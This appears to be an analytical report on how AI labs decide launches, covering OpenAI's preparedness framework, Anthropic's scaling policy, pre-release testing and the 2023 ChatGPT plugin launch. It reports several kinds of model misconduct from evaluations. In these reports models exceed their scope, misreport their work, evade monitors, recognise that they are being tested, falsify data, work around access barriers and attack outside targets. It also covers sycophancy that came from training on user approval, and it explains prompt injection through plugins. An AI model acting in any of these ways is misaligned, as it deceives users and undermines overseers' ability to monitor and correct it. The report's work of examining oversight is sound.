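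A rival's release can also influence OpenAI's safety decisions without any announcement. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a competitor has already raised that baseline, without any change to the written requirements. The public probably wouldn't know unless OpenAI explained it in a system card.

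### When Astra reached Critical

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 analysis, pointed out that the framework was missing rules for Critical models. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capability. Eleven days later, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Some other work on Astra continued under stricter security, and a significant number of jobs remained paused until they met the new requirements.

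OpenAI also announced it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company considered the original 2023 document obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said the changes were both a response to the Hugging Face breach and part of a wider tightening of standards.

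The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical and set out the required safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that OpenAI had made the model harder to use for cyberattacks and would monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the extra measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work". OpenAI released the model that month.

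Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, argues that the company should have drawn these measures from an existing standard instead of improvising them. The dates support that criticism, because OpenAI had promised to write the rule before needing it but wrote much of it in the weeks between suspecting that Astra was Critical and releasing Astra. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* (2026) makes the same complaint and calls on companies to publish their criteria before deciding whether a model meets them.

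Even so, the threshold gave OpenAI a reason, written down 16 months earlier, to stop profitable work. The company says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Without a published definition of Critical, OpenAI would have found it easier to describe Astra as merely a better coding model. The rule's weakness was that OpenAI had not decided what would allow it to resume work after stopping.

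### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI next asked for a fuller argument, called a safety case, before training continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and companies already use them in industries such as nuclear power. Whoever writes a safety case has to explain why the evidence covers the ways the system might fail, whereas a list of passed tests can leave out a danger nobody tested for.

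In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability can bring behaviour that engineers did not foresee. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

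By 18 November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before its public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what the company checks at each review.

Before staff can use a model outside its closed research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security limits and whether monitors can detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Some tests replay records of earlier work by Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would have behaved. Staff then use the model with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.

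Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and rechecks the alerts the model triggered while staff were using it. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

Commercial pressure usually grows as a launch approaches, so it is useful to review a model before staff start using it. A reviewer who finds a serious fault at that stage does not have to disappoint customers who expect the model within days. The early review also covers harm the model could do inside the company, which a check before public release would come too late to prevent.

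OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But it said only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the company's senior safety committee. A model could therefore pass a required safety review without going before that group.

OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that both new models were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. The April 2025 framework therefore appears to remain in force, with the staged reviews and early safety-case guidelines added in separate documents. The promised rewrite would need to combine the framework with those documents and define what a Critical model must pass.

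In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, weaker set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. According to Not For Private Gain, breaking these rules can bring penalties under SB 53, but the framework omits OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model and largely applies to models released outside the company. The omission makes that promise, OpenAI's most demanding, harder to enforce than the framework's more modest rules.

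### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic changed its safety bar before OpenAI did, and in a different direction. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level for which it lacked adequate protections. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

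Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Some protections that Anthropic once promised to put in place alone became measures that it thinks all leading developers should adopt together. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, grades its own progress against the roadmap's goals, and publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. The policy also provides for outside reviews of some of those reports.

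Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings over two years of using it, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

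A separate appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. *Time* reported when the policy came out that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under those terms, a company in second place would have less reason to delay than the leader, even if its model were just as dangerous.

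In Gan's model of the race, one lab slowing down alone still reduced the danger, though far less than all three could together. But Gan assumed that all the labs were equally careful, so the model cannot show what happens in the case that worries Anthropic, where a cautious company drops out and reckless ones take its place.

A company also has some reason to give up a promise it does not expect to keep, since customers and governments might otherwise rely on it. But Anthropic wrote the original rule for a time when pausing would be expensive, and dropped it as competition was making a pause more expensive. Risk Reports can give outsiders more information about a danger without requiring Anthropic to do anything about it.

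Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and kept the same main sections, including the one on competitors. Anthropic published marked-up copies of several earlier revisions, showing each change. This makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, although readers still have to work out which changes matter.

### A bar with a number

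METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Elon Musk's company xAI, unlike most developers, relied heavily on numerical test scores. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It also required the model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK.

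An executive cannot easily claim that a model scoring 8% has met a 5% limit, while OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" leaves far more room for argument. But a precise bar may still be low, as the honesty limit shows, and a model can pass a fixed set of questions while helping people who phrase their requests differently. Broader judgement, like OpenAI's, allows a company to consider dangers that the test missed. The best protection against pressure is probably to combine the two, so that a bad score automatically blocks the launch but a good score does not guarantee it.

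By late 2025, twelve companies had published such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. Because these laws make it riskier to break a promise, they also give companies a reason to promise less.

### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision on a launch, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the company's framework, the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", meaning that executives can decide without it. Executives also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair.

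The group can therefore make an executive explain a risky launch, but it cannot block the launch. The board can reverse the decision through its Safety and Security Committee. This veto helps only if directors hear about the launch in time and receive accurate information, and accounts from OpenAI's early years suggest its directors could not rely on getting either.

Helen Toner, who was on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that directors had not known about the launch in advance and learned of it from Twitter. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and had already made similar models available to developers, so its managers may have thought the launch too minor for the board. If so, the people who wanted to launch were also deciding whether the directors needed to know.

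A second account concerns GPT-4. In December 2022, before the model's release, Altman told directors that three enhancements to it had passed a safety review that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Toner asked for the documents and found that only one had passed, according to *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. A director who accepted Altman's statement would have believed that all three had passed the review when two had not yet done so. The account does not show that those two were dangerous, or that Altman knew his statement was wrong.

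The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. After Toner's interview, the board's new chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter. Taylor and another director, Lawrence Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they did not accept her claims and had found Altman highly forthcoming.

Taylor also pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust between them, not over product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. The firm also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

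That conclusion weakens the popular story that directors fired Altman to stop a dangerous product. It does not show whether the two earlier accounts are accurate, because they concern what the board knew in 2022 rather than why it fired him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review in March 2024, so outsiders could not check how the lawyers had dealt with particular approvals.

### The disputed end of the preparedness team

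Directors and executives rely on specialists to find the evidence. OpenAI's first framework gave much of this work to a preparedness team, which was responsible for researching, testing for, monitoring and forecasting severe risks, and for reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said the company called the change streamlining, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team for about five months, moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself.

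OpenAI then denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams now handled the separate risks, and disagreed mainly over whether this still amounted to a preparedness team.

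Spreading safety work across product groups may have advantages. A biologist who works beside the engineers can raise a problem while they are still building the model, whereas a central team may write warnings that nobody reads. But a central team can notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible if it misses something. Specialists inside a product group may also find it harder to delay their own colleagues' work.

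OpenAI slowed work on Astra soon after the reported change, which is evidence that someone could still stop a model. The company did not say who made the decision, and it is too early to tell whether the new arrangement makes such decisions less likely.

### What makes a veto real

Anyone with a real veto over a launch needs to be independent of those who gain from it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more independent than the Safety Advisory Group. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can require OpenAI to halt a release. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required its directors to consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety.

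However, according to Not For Private Gain, all the nonprofit's directors except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The rule specifies which interests these directors must ignore, but they still hold both positions.

The committee also needs evidence that executives have not selected for it. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff. On 27 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company resumed such tests on 7 July, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. It has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this at the time.

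The committee's authority over release dates is easier to demonstrate. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available evidence that OpenAI's board-level veto works, although the public does not know how long the delays lasted or how much they cost.

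A company can also make stopping the default. Under OpenAI's August rules, if its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Nobody has to prove that the danger is real, which helps when the evidence is incomplete and delay is expensive.

Such a rule still needs someone to act on it. 日本時事新聞 reported that when a research model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the slowest step may now be deciding to give the order.

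Finally, a veto needs a written record. Toner could check what Altman had told the board because the joint review with Microsoft had produced documents. OpenAI's framework now requires the company to record the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. Outside auditors may see more. The public learned about the committee's two formal requests for delay only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

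## Testing before launch and acting on the results

A reviewer who can stop a launch needs test results that arrive in time and apply to the product customers will get. Both conditions depend on the testing window, which is the time testers have before launch with the model or a near-final version of it. News reports usually give only the length of this window.

Suppose a company gives testers four weeks with a model. If its engineers keep training the model during that time, the testers will have studied a version that nobody will use. If the testers check only whether the model helps with hacking and biological weapons, they won't learn whether it lies about its work. If they all work for the company, they may overlook the same problems it does. If they report a serious fault on the last afternoon, the company must either launch with the fault or delay the launch.

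Testers who start early have more time, but engineers will keep changing the version they test. If they wait for the final version, they have only a few days to test it, with almost no time left for repairs. A company can ease this conflict by running long tests on an early version and repeating a smaller set on the final one, provided it is willing to delay the launch if the results differ.

### From six months to a few days

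The usual point of comparison is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Later reports described six months of testing before the release. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023), Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's work on making models do what people want, said OpenAI had spent about six months after the initial training fine-tuning GPT-4 to be safer and easier to use. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen material, in this case people's ratings of the model's answers. The six months therefore included ordinary product development, and an individual tester may have had the model for much less time.

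A long period of fine-tuning lets engineers correct faults as testers find them, but the lab must still judge whether the model is ready to release. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that GPT-4 was flawed and that the question was how flawed. OpenAI released it because it considered the safeguards effective enough.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a fixed launch date in May. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

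In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the work told the newspaper that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI was preparing to release a model called o3 as early as the following week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, and that one who was still testing for the company called the approach "reckless".

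Two of the newspaper's findings concerned what OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had promised to build specialised versions of its models to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. This takes custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts, but OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, saved versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

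### Can automation make up for the lost time?

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation helps labs review large numbers of test sessions. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran it on simulated replays of 54,218 tasks from its staff's earlier work with Codex. A monitoring program checked the sessions, which people could not have read in a few days, and flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

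Automated tests can be wrong, and people are needed to notice the errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several examples. In one biology test, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions inferred that only one would, because a label in the test's software included the words "single true". OpenAI discovered this by analysing transcripts. Astra scored 100% on a hacking test, partly because it remembered flaws that had been public for years, so OpenAI had to build a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI also found that the automatic marking in another hacking test could not reliably determine whether a model had found the right flaw.

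Automation reduces the time it takes to run a test much more than the time it takes to design one and interpret the result. Better tools also don't seem to explain the shorter testing periods. If they did, testers should have been able to cover as much as before, but the *Financial Times*' sources said the work had become less thorough.

Those sources were anonymous, and few testers anywhere think they have had enough time. The finding about fine-tuned versions is firmer because it does not depend on them. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini said GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. Faster software does not make up for leaving out that kind of test.

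The claim about checkpoints is harder to assess, because two versions can have nearly identical scores in mathematics and coding and still respond to users quite differently. Within two weeks of the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI released an update that showed this.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

In at least one well-documented case in 2026, outside evaluators still had only days to test a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a version that let it read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

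Despite the apparently enormous improvement, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing window was short and the model often mentioned the evaluation. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. More time alone would not have solved this problem, but it might have allowed Apollo to build scenarios that were harder to recognise.

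The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to get other programmers to accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell to what extent Astra attacked these targets because it suspected it was in a simulation. When OpenAI published the results, the institute was still running experiments to find out.

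It also did not complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks with tools. This gap was unfortunate because OpenAI's own staff had found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' had. When they told it to hide what it was doing, it sometimes got past their monitors. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released the model. It said it was comfortable doing so because Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions in the first place. This argument is reasonable, but much of the evidence for it comes from the kind of test that Apollo said a model might recognise.

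OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but gave an outside evaluator only three days to test it. Evaluators who want a near-final version have to wait until the engineers have almost finished, and by then customers are impatient. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that Altman had to apologise to paying subscribers who could not use Astra at launch.

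Some of the published results changed after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had altered several benchmark figures in its announcement by the following evening. On 9 September the company added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that staff had misconfigured. People were evidently still checking the results after the model's release, though none of these changes shows that Astra was more dangerous than OpenAI had said.

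### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal keeping flattery in check.

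OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of things like mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The results were also generally good in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with other people's. However, none of the offline tests on which OpenAI based its launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

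The A/B test was more seriously flawed because it measured whether people liked the answers, when the model's fault was that it had become too good at being liked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that the models' answers look preferable without being better.

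OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Several of them said this GPT-4o update felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to choose between good figures and concerns that its testers could not measure. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

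The decision to release the update was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Experts sometimes dislike changes that everyone else welcomes, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and had not planned to publicise it, so hardly anyone would have minded if it had spent another week finding out what felt wrong.

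OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday and watched the response over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came three to four days after the rollout began, and the withdrawal was complete after about five days.

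The withdrawal was quick, and it supports OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and learning about their risks from real use. A weekend of public use revealed what the company's tests had missed. But withdrawing the software could not undo any decision that somebody had already made on the model's advice, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal matters.

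OpenAI did not mention rivals or revenue when it explained the mistake. Its first and shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the uneasy testers. But people who like a product tend to use it more, which is good for sales. If a company lets approval and usage decide its launches, commercial motives can influence the result without any executive asking for speed. That is a plausible account of the April 2025 mistake, but the post-mortem doesn't establish it.

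OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

### The model OpenAI held back

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled a launch partly because of deception. The Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that on 28 September 2026 the company announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. GPT-6 Astra had come out only 25 days before the announcement.

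The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at staying within what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

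Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which OpenAI means giving up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An agent that stops whenever it is blocked is safe, but its user may come back an hour later to find nothing done. If it always looks for a workaround, it will finish more tasks but will sometimes do things it isn't authorized to do.

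GPT-6 Astra had shown the problem in OpenAI's simulations. Asked to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service's settings and used the key to read the company's Slack messages. The user had asked for help with a fault, not for that. Even so, GPT-6 Astra was much better behaved than the model before it:

| What OpenAI's testers measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
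|---|---|---|
| Tried to work around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, under the default rules on asking permission | 8% | 3% |

These tests were deliberately difficult, so the figures are not rates for everyday use. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of GPT-6 Astra, which itself worked around a barrier in about one test in five. But Jain gave no scores in the statement, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the Wall Street Journal did not name the two evaluations. The cancelled model may have been slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra or much worse. It may even have been safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

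Jain said OpenAI had an "extremely high bar" for products it gives to users, but outside researchers could not check this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. Barez wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

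### What holding back cost

OpenAI released the next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). That was 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had intended.

Customers still had other OpenAI models to use. GPT-6 Astra remained on sale, and OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation, as Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol before November. It hoped to train the cancelled model's base, the underlying system before its final training, into later versions of GPT-6, so it did not expect to lose everything it had spent.

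The delay still hurt OpenAI commercially. OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developers' conference, which would have been a good place to launch a new flagship model. thezvi thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position with Opus 5.5. OpenAI was earning nearly $1 billion a week. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5%, which is only a guess, the delay cost between $115 million and $325 million in sales, a substantial amount but one that OpenAI's reserves could cover.

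GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI eventually released, was a better product than GPT-6 Astra, which it replaced. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Those gains are little evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily solve the problem, and seven weeks is a short time to check whether it has.

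### Caution or ordinary business?

In remarks that 杨 reported in *Altman：GPT-6.1 Astra安全不达标，没有IPO时间线，OpenAI不受Muse的威胁*, Altman called the September cancellation a normal event. He said OpenAI often builds a model, finds in testing that it misses the standard, improves it and releases it later. On this view, the decision is less flattering to OpenAI, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product that any software company would hold back.

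Altman may have had reasons to play the matter down just before a conference, but the reading fits the facts fairly well. Customers who give an agent access to their files will be angry when it oversteps, so caution about safety also largely served sales. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose main regression was that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, which few customers would ever notice. The comparison is imperfect because Astra was better behaved than its predecessor in most other ways. Still, it suggests that a model that customers loved and that mainly endangered other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's caution.

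The ordinary-business reading doesn't explain everything, however. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which many customers pay for, and OpenAI gave up that advantage for at least a few weeks. It also said publicly that the reason was safety, when it could have let an unannounced October date slip without comment. OpenAI was careful, though it also had a commercial reason to be, since another agent that ignored its limits would have been very expensive after the attack on Hugging Face and a summer of similar incidents.

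OpenAI launched in April 2025, when waiting would have cost it almost nothing, but cancelled a launch in September 2026, when waiting was expensive. The main difference seems to have been the evidence. In 2025 the figures were good and the doubts came from a few people's impressions, whereas in 2026 the tests showed that the model had got worse. In both cases OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and decided how much to tell the public. The cancellation is consistent with its promise to let deception block a launch. Its promise to listen to testers who have only a hunch remains largely unproven, because in September the testers had figures to support their concerns.

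### Warning signs before a launch

It may be reasonable for a manager to prefer usage figures to a tester's impression if the figures could have detected the problem the tester is worried about. But if a tester says that a model feels too eager to please, a high approval rating doesn't address the concern and may even be a symptom of the problem. A short delay to turn the impression into a specific test is usually less disruptive than an argument over whose judgement counts.

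Developers commonly test an earlier version of a model, which is often sensible because it leaves time for fixes. This becomes a problem when nobody repeats the important tests after the last changes. The GPT-4o update shows why a company has to test all the changes together, even if it has already tested each one separately. A developer that calls a checkpoint "near-final" should be able to say what changed afterwards and which results it checked again.

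Launch dates are the most visible sign of commercial pressure and the easiest to misread, because every company plans ahead. A planned date is more worrying if a bad test result can't change it. OpenAI planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra before its testers were satisfied, but moved the date after a bad result. The Washington Post reported that for GPT-4o in 2024, staff fitted the tests to the launch date instead. A safety team in that position can usually report on time only by testing less.

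## The 2023 ChatGPT plugin launch: what OpenAI shipped and what it held back

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins, outside services that ChatGPT could call to fetch information or act for the user. Until then, ChatGPT could only produce text, so a person had to send the email it drafted or book the hotel it described. Once ChatGPT could send emails and book rooms itself, a mistake or someone tricking it could have consequences outside the conversation.

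OpenAI set separate limits on what each tool could do, which companies could connect their services and which customers had access. Some of these limits were much tighter than others.

### How a plugin worked

To offer a plugin, a company needed an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. It then wrote a specification listing the requests the API accepted and a short file, called a manifest, describing the plugin. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), includes a sample manifest for a to-do list manager. The manifest contains a name and description for people, a separate name and description for the model, the address of the specification, the login method and a contact email.

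At the start of a conversation, the user chose which plugins to switch on. OpenAI then put a compact description of each one into a message visible to ChatGPT but not to the user, according to company documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* The model decided when a plugin was relevant. In an example from The Decoder, a user asks where to spend a few nights in Paris, and ChatGPT calls the hotel plugin's API and uses the data it returns to write an ordinary reply.

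The model received the user's question, the plugin's description and the service's answer together as text, and a language model has no reliable way to tell which parts to treat as instructions. That left plugins open to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page or document and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. For example, a hotel listing could include a sentence telling ChatGPT to recommend that hotel above all others.

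### The timing of the launch

OpenAI released its new model, GPT-4, to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March, nine days before the plugins (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Microsoft had launched a chatbot in Bing in February, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in the same week as the plugin launch. Bing could already look things up online, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) said plugins put ChatGPT on a par with it. The article also quoted The Verge's observation that Bing could tell a traveller about flights and hotels, but ChatGPT could help book them.

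OpenAI said users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, and Altman described them as heavily requested, though "very experimental still". Many developers were already experimenting with similar tools, which weakened the case for delay because people could connect a language model to the internet without OpenAI's help. But most ChatGPT users were not going to build their own tools, so the launch would still expose many more people to the risks.

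The dates show that OpenAI had an opportunity and active rivals, but not why it launched that week. OpenAI had been working on the idea for some time. It introduced WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, in late 2021. Murgia (2023) reported in *OpenAI's red team* that the chemist Andrew White had used plugins during GPT-4 testing to give the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Twelve partner companies also had plugins ready on launch day, which they could hardly have built in response to Bard. OpenAI could still have chosen the launch week with a competitor in mind.

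### Known risks and the limits on each tool

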